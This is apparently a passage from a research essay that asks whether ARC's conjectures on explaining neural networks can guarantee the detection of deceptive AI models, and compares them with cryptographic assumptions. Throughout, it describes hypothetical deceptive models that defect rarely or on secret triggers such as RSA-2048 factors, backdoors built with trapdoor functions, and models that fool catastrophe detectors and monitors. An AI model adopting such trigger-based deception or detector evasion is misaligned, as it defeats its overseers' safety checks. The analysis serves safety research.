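| They separate mechanisms | Honest and deceptive behaviour have different explanations | No definition of "different"; Christiano gave about 20% to a sufficient version |
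| The detector uses them correctly | An algorithm flags deception and little else | No algorithm |
| Deception has a formal stand-in | A mathematical definition captures "deceptive" or "catastrophic" | No agreed definition |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues informally that explanations of trained networks needn't be longer than the networks themselves. ARC says it would also be an outrageous coincidence if an object had far more independent structure than its own description could hold. This argument applies the no-coincidence principle to explanations themselves, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts the principle.

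The argument that explaining a model is computationally feasible starts from the fact that training found the model. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain logical formula. Each condition in the formula involves three variables, so it holds for 7/8 of inputs. If the formula is random and has 500 conditions, a reasonable estimate of the probability of catastrophe is (7/8)⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁹. If training selected a formula that many inputs satisfy, this estimate is far too low. But the selection must then have depended on some information that distinguished this formula from a random one, and obtaining that information took no more computation than training did. ARC hopes to collect the same information in parallel with training. The example makes it plausible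 that this much computation is enough to obtain the information, but not that anyone can put it into a form that an estimator can use.

Finding a formal stand-in for good behaviour may be as hard as finding explanations. Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asks for a well-defined function that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world, even if it is too slow to use in practice. He considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. One option is to defer to what the user would eventually decide, but then a model could score well by influencing the user's judgement instead of improving the world. Winer suggests that anomaly detection might help to distinguish the two. But if the definition of good behaviour relied on the detector, a proof that the detector works would be circular unless someone could justify the detector separately.

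### What a proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would settle

A proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would show at most that explanations exist for reversible circuits with property P. Everything else in the table would remain as uncertain as before.

An attempt to derive the theorem from the conjecture fails quickly, even with a formal definition of betrayal. Let D be a circuit that runs a model on an input and outputs 1 if the model's answer is a betrayal. ARC's construction turns D into a reversible circuit C that has property P exactly when the model never betrays anyone. If the model never does, the conjecture guarantees that V accepts C with some advice π, so a developer could search for π and raise an alarm if there is none.

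But the conjecture would still be true if V accepted every circuit that ARC's construction produces, whatever D is, because random circuits almost never have this form. Such a V would pass every deceptive model.

A stronger K could require V to reject the deceptive models that training produces. The theorem would then follow in a line or two, but only because K would be little more than the claim that the detector works. A useful K would have to be about explanations in general and still imply something about trained models. Neither the no-coincidence conjecture nor its versions for graphs and neural networks does both.

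A proof could still help alignment indirectly if it came with a specific V whose advice describes structure. The Alignment Research Center would regard that as a step towards formalising heuristic arguments.

### Estimating the probability of catastrophe instead

ARC's other route, the training plan behind the matching sampling principle, doesn't require a definition of deception. The developer trains the model until its estimated probability of triggering the catastrophe detector C is low enough. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant, where C checks whether a plan the assistant suggests would cause large-scale harm, for instance by creating a doomsday device. C may be too slow to run on every plan after deployment, and in an emergency there may be no safe action to fall back on if C rejects a plan.

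Estimating the probability of catastrophe could expose a deceptive assistant even if it never misbehaves in a test. However good it is at recognising tests, it probably has a small chance of mistaking one for a real opportunity. An honest assistant would almost never suggest a working doomsday device by accident, because catastrophic plans are complicated. The deceptive assistant should therefore have a higher probability of catastrophe, and the estimate only has to be accurate enough to reveal the difference.

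A deceptive model might not need to recognise tests. Suppose it defects at random on one input in 10 billion. If training uses a billion inputs, there is a 90% chance that it never defects in training. With a billion uses a day, it would then defect about 110 times in three years of deployment. Sampling would probably miss this risk, but a good enough estimate of the defection rate from the model's weights would reveal it.

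#### A catastrophe detector that no model can fool

The developer needs a C that has a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe and that a useful model can almost always avoid triggering. The Alignment Research Center doesn't know how to build one. Its default approach is to use a weaker, trusted AI that would have more time to think, could question the stronger model and run experiments, and would flag any part of a plan it didn't understand.

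C doesn't have to be reliable. Even if it detects only one catastrophic plan in a million, a deceptive model will still trigger it more often than an honest one. But if the stronger model can identify a catastrophic plan that C will never detect, it can use that plan without raising the estimate. The estimate also won't distinguish deceptive models from honest ones if C mistakes harmless plans for catastrophic ones more often than it detects a deceptive model's catastrophic plans.

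ARC's answer is to bring anomaly detection back. Let A(x) be 1 if C approves the model's output on input x for an unusual reason, and 0 otherwise. The Alignment Research Center proposes to train the model M to minimise

E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}]

which is the probability that C reports a catastrophe or approves the output for an unusual reason. So this route avoids the problem of distinguishing mechanisms only if no model can fool C. Otherwise it needs the algorithm that is missing from the first route.

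#### A description of future inputs

A probability of catastrophe is always defined over some set of inputs, and Hilton points out that failures can become much more common when the inputs change.

Matolcsi gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose that each property appears twice in 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability 8 × 10⁻¹², so the chance of even one such prompt in a billion is less than 1%. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. If all three properties actually occurred together in one prompt in 100,000, there would be about 10,000 such prompts in a billion, and a sample of 10,000 would still contain none of them about 90% of the time. The correlation comes from how people write prompts,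 so no analysis of the model's weights is guaranteed to reveal it.

ARC holds that the estimate only has to reflect what the model itself has learned about its inputs. That may be enough to catch a model that plans its betrayal, but Matolcsi doubts it would be enough to predict accidental failures. A model probably hasn't learned, in any useful sense, how often some odd prompt will make it misbehave.

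A deceptive model could also wait for an input that testers can't produce. In Christiano's example, the model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The model can check the factors by multiplying them. Testers who guess at random have less than one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of finding them, so even a perfect estimate of the risk on the testers' inputs would be too small for training to usefully reduce. The Alignment Research Center accepts that the description of inputs must be flexible enough to cover cases that nobody can generate, including this one. Such a description would deal with this trigger, but the testers would have to think of the trigger first.

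If the model assigns a high probability to a particular signal arriving, ARC wants the estimate to include that probability. Matolcsi replies that extracting this probability from a model that is hiding it is just the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

#### Training against the estimate

Training a model to lower the estimate creates a further risk, because training will also keep changes to the weights that lower the estimate without making the model safer. The estimate therefore has to be accurate for the weights that this training finds, which may be very different from typical ones.

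The "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle partly covers this. It fixes the estimator G first and then allows any training algorithm T, including one that looks for weights on which G does badly. But to train against the estimate, T needs an explanation at every step, so it has to run the explaining algorithm E, which the principle supplies only after T is fixed. Developers might get round this by updating T and E together, one step at a time, but the principle as stated doesn't guarantee that this works.

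### What an error of one in a million allows

Suppose someone solves all these problems, and the estimator is never wrong by more than one in a million per use. A developer trains a model until its estimated probability of catastrophe is 0. The true probability could still be one in a million, so over a billion uses the developer can claim only that the expected number of catastrophes is at most 1,000. If the true probability is one in a million and the uses are independent, the chance of avoiding all catastrophes is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, practically zero. A billion uses is not many, since people query language models billions of times a day, according to Angell, Singhal and colleagues in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

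The table shows how much smaller the error would have to be. The last column holds even if failures are not independent, because the chance of at least one catastrophe is never more than the expected number of catastrophes.

| Largest error per use | Expected catastrophes in a billion uses | Guaranteed chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | At most 1,000 | No guarantee |
| 10⁻⁹ | At most 1 | No guarantee |
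| 10⁻¹⁰ | At most 0.1 | 90% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | At most 0.01 | 99% |
| 10⁻¹² | At most 0.001 | 99.9% |

A practical guarantee that deception gets caught would need an estimator that is far better than sampling on trained networks. If the risk of failure is 10⁻¹¹ per test, it takes about 300 billion tests to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure. The matching sampling principle allows an estimator to miss such a risk completely unless it has time for about 100 billion runs.

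The figures are worse if the bound holds only on average over training runs. If the average error is one in a million, one run in 100 could still produce a model with an estimated risk of 0 but a true risk of one in 10,000. That model would cause about 100,000 catastrophes in a billion uses.

An unreliable catastrophe detector weakens the guarantee further. If C detects only one catastrophe in a million, a model that acted catastrophically every time would trigger C with probability one in a million, so an estimate of 0 with an error of one in a million would not rule out any level of risk. Guaranteeing a true risk below 10⁻¹¹ would require an error below 10⁻¹⁷.

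An expected number of catastrophes also doesn't show whether they would happen separately or all at once. A thousand expected catastrophes could mean a thousand separate failures, which people might notice and correct after the first few. It could also mean a one-in-a-million chance that every copy of the model defects on all billion uses, because the same signal triggers them all.

### The direction of the reduction

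Rabin's proof shows how to use any successful method of breaking the code to factor N, and anybody can check the factors. People can also try to solve the factoring problem directly, without an encrypted message. Their long record of failure is evidence that the messages are safe.

The theorem about deception would turn a missed deception into a counterexample to K. But the counterexample would be a model that everyone believes to be honest, or something built from it, so nobody would know that K had failed. If no counterexample ever appeared, K might be true, or the deceptive models might all have escaped detection.

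A codebreaker could also stay quiet, so cryptographers can't be sure they would hear about every break. But they can invite the public to solve the underlying problem. Alignment researchers can do something similar by training models to deceive and checking whether the detector catches them, though this tests the detector only on kinds of deception that people know how to create. A miss wouldn't necessarily refute K, because there might be a suitable explanation that the search failed to find. Refuting K would require showing that no explanation of the permitted length works, and there may be no short proof of that.

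The reductions that researchers have proved for hidden behaviour go in the opposite direction. The theorem about circuits by Christiano and colleagues shows that an efficient defender would break a cryptographic assumption. Srivastava proves a similar result using trapdoor one-way functions, which only someone with a secret can easily reverse. That person can trigger bad behaviour after deployment, and no efficient tester without the secret can do noticeably better than guessing whether the model is safe. In both cases, greater confidence in the cryptography should make people more confident that bad behaviour can stay hidden.

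To protect the developer, a reduction would have to extract the solution to some hard problem from a model that deceives successfully. The model's answers would be no help until it defected, so the reduction would have to get the solution from the weights or the training record. Without such a reduction, the developer might not learn that K was false until the model defected.

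## Are these conjectures external and falsifiable in the way cryptographic assumptions are?

Even with a reduction, a guarantee against deception would be only as good as the conjecture behind it. Cryptographers have tried to set standards for which assumptions to trust. In a position paper, Goldwasser and Kalai complain that many newer assumptions are complex to define, hard to interpret and sometimes hard to separate from the schemes that use them. They argue mainly for relying on assumptions that are independent of the scheme, and they also want every assumption to have substantial implications for complexity theory.

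### Externality

An assumption is external if people can state and study it without mentioning the system whose security depends on it. The assumption that factoring is hard is external, since mathematicians studied factoring for centuries before anyone used it for encryption. A company could instead "prove" its new cipher secure by assuming that nobody can break it, but the proof would be valid but worthless. That assumption might be falsifiable even though it isn't external, because anyone who broke the cipher could demonstrate it.

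The no-coincidence conjecture of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is external. It concerns reversible circuits, a verifier and advice strings, so a complexity theorist could work on it without knowing about neural networks. It also has the substantial implications that Goldwasser and Kalai ask for, because refuting it would almost certainly involve proving P ≠ NP.

Claims about one model's explanation are not external. Suppose a developer has an explanation π of why model M behaves well in training, and assumes that π won't account for any output with which M betrays its users. Nobody can study this assumption without M's weights and π, which the developer may keep secret. The next model will need a new assumption that nobody has examined. Like the company's assumption about its cipher, the developer's assumption is little more than the claim that the safeguard works.

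Like a trained model, an encryption key is a single object that nobody has studied. But its owner picks the primes at random, so the assumption that products of random primes are hard to factor covers almost every key. Training doesn't pick a model at random from any collection that theorists understand. The soundness condition in ARC's conjecture concerns random circuits, which is partly why the conjecture is external and also why it implies so little about trained models.

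The matching sampling principle mentions networks, but no particular one. ARC also has a version about programs that stop after at most a million steps, which doesn't mention networks. But because "mechanistic" has no formal definition, an outsider who claimed to have a counterexample might have to persuade ARC's researchers that it counted.

### Conjectures that something exists

Under Naor's definition, an assumption is falsifiable if a challenger can efficiently check that someone has broken it. The no-coincidence conjecture requires only that some verifier works, so the challenger has nothing specific to check. Showing that one verifier fails doesn't break the conjecture, because another may still work.

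The same is true of a basic assumption in cryptography, that one-way functions exist. Inverting one candidate function doesn't refute this, since the other candidates may still be hard to invert. Anyone who builds a real system has to pick a particular function, and the assumption that this function is one-way is falsifiable. (Leonid Levin constructed a special function that is one-way if any function is, so an efficient way to invert it would refute the general claim too. There is no evident counterpart for ARC's verifiers.)

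Dunbar and Aaronson write that if ARC's conjecture is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that AI models probably contain some. The claim that such circuits can be common seems too strong, because the conjecture would be false if every verifier missed some circuits with property P, however rare those circuits were.

### Testing a particular verifier

Once someone proposes a particular verifier V, its soundness and completeness can be tested separately.

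To test soundness, a challenger could publish 1,000 random circuits and invite people to find advice that makes V accept them. If V is as sound as the conjecture requires, at most about ten of the circuits should have such advice, and the chance that more than 30 do is less than one in 10 million. Finding accepted advice for more than 30 would therefore be convincing evidence that V is unsound, and the challenger could check the advice just by running V.

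But V could be unsound without anyone being able to show it. Soundness requires that no suitable advice exists, and people can only refute it with advice they find. The factoring assumption doesn't have this problem because it is only about what an efficient algorithm can find. A weaker form of soundness, that no efficient algorithm finds accepted advice for more than 1% of random circuits, would be falsifiable in the same way. Some verifiers don't require an assumption. For example, a counting argument proves that the compression verifier is sound.

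Completeness is much harder to test. A refuter has to present a circuit with property P and show that V rejects it for every advice string π. Checking property P directly is feasible for n = 20, but takes about 10²⁴ runs of the circuit for n = 40. Ruling out every π is even harder, because if π can be as long as the circuit's description, there may be around 2^231,000 strings to try even for n = 20.

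A short proof that the circuit has property P wouldn't help the refuter, because V could accept that proof as advice. Theorists showed in 1990 that a refuter with enough computing power could use a long series of questions and answers to convince an efficient challenger that the circuit has property P and that V rejects all advice. But the known methods require the refuter to do an exponential amount of work.

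A public contest to find circuits without suitable advice wouldn't solve the problem either, because an entrant could submit an obfuscated circuit and keep secret the random choices used to make it. If the rules required entrants to publish how they made their circuits, that information could serve as the advice.

### Testing a particular estimator

Estimators are easier to test because they output a number. A tester can check whether an estimator's error is within the matching sampling principle's limit by running the network about 100/ε² times and averaging the results. This average is typically ten times as accurate as the principle requires the estimator to be. For ε = 0.01, this takes about a million runs.

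ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge is a public test of this kind. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* defines an entry's score as its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, or by 0.1 if it used less than a tenth. If an entry exceeds the budget, the scorer replaces all its predictions with zeros. Even this simple test needs safeguards against cheating. ARC warned in its announcement that entrants could alter the tool that counts operations, and in Phase 2 the organisers prohibited any computation outside that tool.

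The networks in the challenge have random weights, so the estimator needs no advice, and nobody can blame a poor result on a bad π. ARC's own method did worse than sampling on networks with eight layers. That is clear evidence against this version of the method on such networks, but not against every other mechanistic estimator. ARC's prediction that the best algorithms will avoid sampling is similarly hard to refute, because it concerns the best possible algorithms rather than the best ones entered.

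For trained networks, a poor estimate might mean only that nobody has found the right π. The "train and explain" version of the principle reduces this problem. If someone specifies a training algorithm, an explaining algorithm and an estimator, anyone with enough computing power can run all three with many random seeds and measure the average error. A large error would refute the claim that this combination works.

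Heavy sampling can't check estimates for very rare events. Testers could instead build networks for which they already know the answer, but an estimator that works on those might still fail on a network that nobody designed.

### Random tanh networks and anomaly detection

Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture about random tanh networks also requires only that some verifier exists, but a small experiment could provide evidence against it. For n = 20, each network has only about a million relevant inputs, so a laptop could test them all. If the property is as common as a simple estimate suggests, no verifier could meet the conjecture's requirements at that size, but disproving the conjecture would also require an argument about larger networks. The experiment is possible only because the property probably isn't rare. Repairing the conjecture with a rarer property would make it as hard to refute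 as ARC's.

Anomaly detection still lacks a precise conjecture to test, although ARC's post about the no-coincidence conjecture describes anomaly detection as a "formally specified" task. Researchers can test a particular detector on a particular benchmark, as EleutherAI did with its quirky models, but a poor score refutes only the claim that the detector works on that benchmark. The game about backdoors is precise, but it covers a different problem.

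| Claim | External? | Can people show that it is false? |
|---|---|---|
| No efficient algorithm factors random products of large primes | Yes | Yes, by factoring them |
| One-way functions exist | Yes | Not by breaking an ordinary candidate |
| No-coincidence conjecture | Yes | Not by breaking one verifier |
| A particular verifier is sound | Yes | Yes, if they can find enough accepted advice |
| A particular verifier is complete | Yes | Only with exponential work, as far as anyone knows |
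| Matching sampling principle | Mostly, but "mechanistic" is undefined | Not until someone defines "mechanistic", and then not by breaking one estimator |
| A particular estimator matches sampling on random networks | Yes | Yes, by heavy sampling |
| Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture | Yes | Experiments could give strong evidence against the current wording |
| Anomaly detection will catch model M's betrayals | No | There is no formal statement to refute |

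### What counts as evidence

Cryptographers assume that something can't be done efficiently, so each failed attack makes the assumption a little more credible. ARC's conjectures are mainly claims that something can be done, so a failed attempt to explain a network is weak evidence against them. Successful explanations would support the conjectures, as would people trying hard to build an inexplicable circuit and failing.

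Few people seem to have tried to refute the no-coincidence conjecture, which has been public for less than two years. ARC believes it because of an intuition about coincidences, and acknowledges that this is quite different from the usual reasons for believing conjectures in complexity theory. The intuition may be a good reason, but it isn't evidence that the conjecture has withstood attempts to refute it.

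The estimation challenge has attracted more people. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one participant reviewed 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the participant's own. Nearly all of those were undocumented, which the census attributes to prizes that reward a good score whether or not the entrant explains the method. The entrants also worked only on random networks. AIcrowd describes the ultimate goal, methods for trained networks, as "remarkably hard".

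Cryptographic assumptions have a much longer record of testing. Goldwasser attributes much of the field's strength to decades of open research, independent peer review and attempts to break its systems. More recently, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a better attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard one. Neither attack affected any system in use.

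These two results also show that some failures are much easier to check than others. The attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, points out that the attackers can share their code and let anyone confirm that it recovers keys and forges signatures. The AES attack is a subtler speed-up, which is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to check that it proves the right theorem. A refutation of ARC's conjecture would also need this kind of checking, since running a program could not demonstrate it.

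### How cryptographic assumptions fail

In November 2026 Anthropic released results about lattices, the regular grids of points behind several cryptographic schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about lattices with extra algebraic structure in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that the current American standards would gain security against quantum computers much more slowly than cryptographers had believed if engineers scaled them up in a certain way. At the sizes now in use, however, the new attack takes vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from practical.

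An assumption can therefore fail for very large problems while the systems that depend on it remain safe for now. ARC's conjecture also concerns what happens as n grows, so a refutation might involve only circuits far larger than any real network, and a proof might provide a verifier that is useful only at such sizes.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 are unrelated to the lattice results. The two companies found them separately and say that the weaknesses "have always existed". Until 2026, then, people were relying on some cryptography that was weaker than they thought, even though it had survived earlier attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed which algorithms are affected, how they found the weaknesses, or how much computation an attack would take. It is therefore unclear whether any standard assumption is false or whether some problem is merely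 easier than expected, and the public can't check the findings as it could check the attack on HAWK.

Two companies found such weaknesses within months, which suggests that an assumption's record of resisting human attacks may be a poor guide to how well it will resist attacks by AI. The conjectures about explanations have barely been tested, even by people. AI models could change this quickly, and ARC encouraged entrants in its challenge to use them, partly to learn how much the models could contribute.

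When a cryptographic assumption becomes doubtful, engineers can often switch to another. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the American post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, which they say rely on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can replace any one scheme quickly. A developer whose safety guarantee depended on a conjecture about explanations would have no comparable alternative if the conjecture failed.
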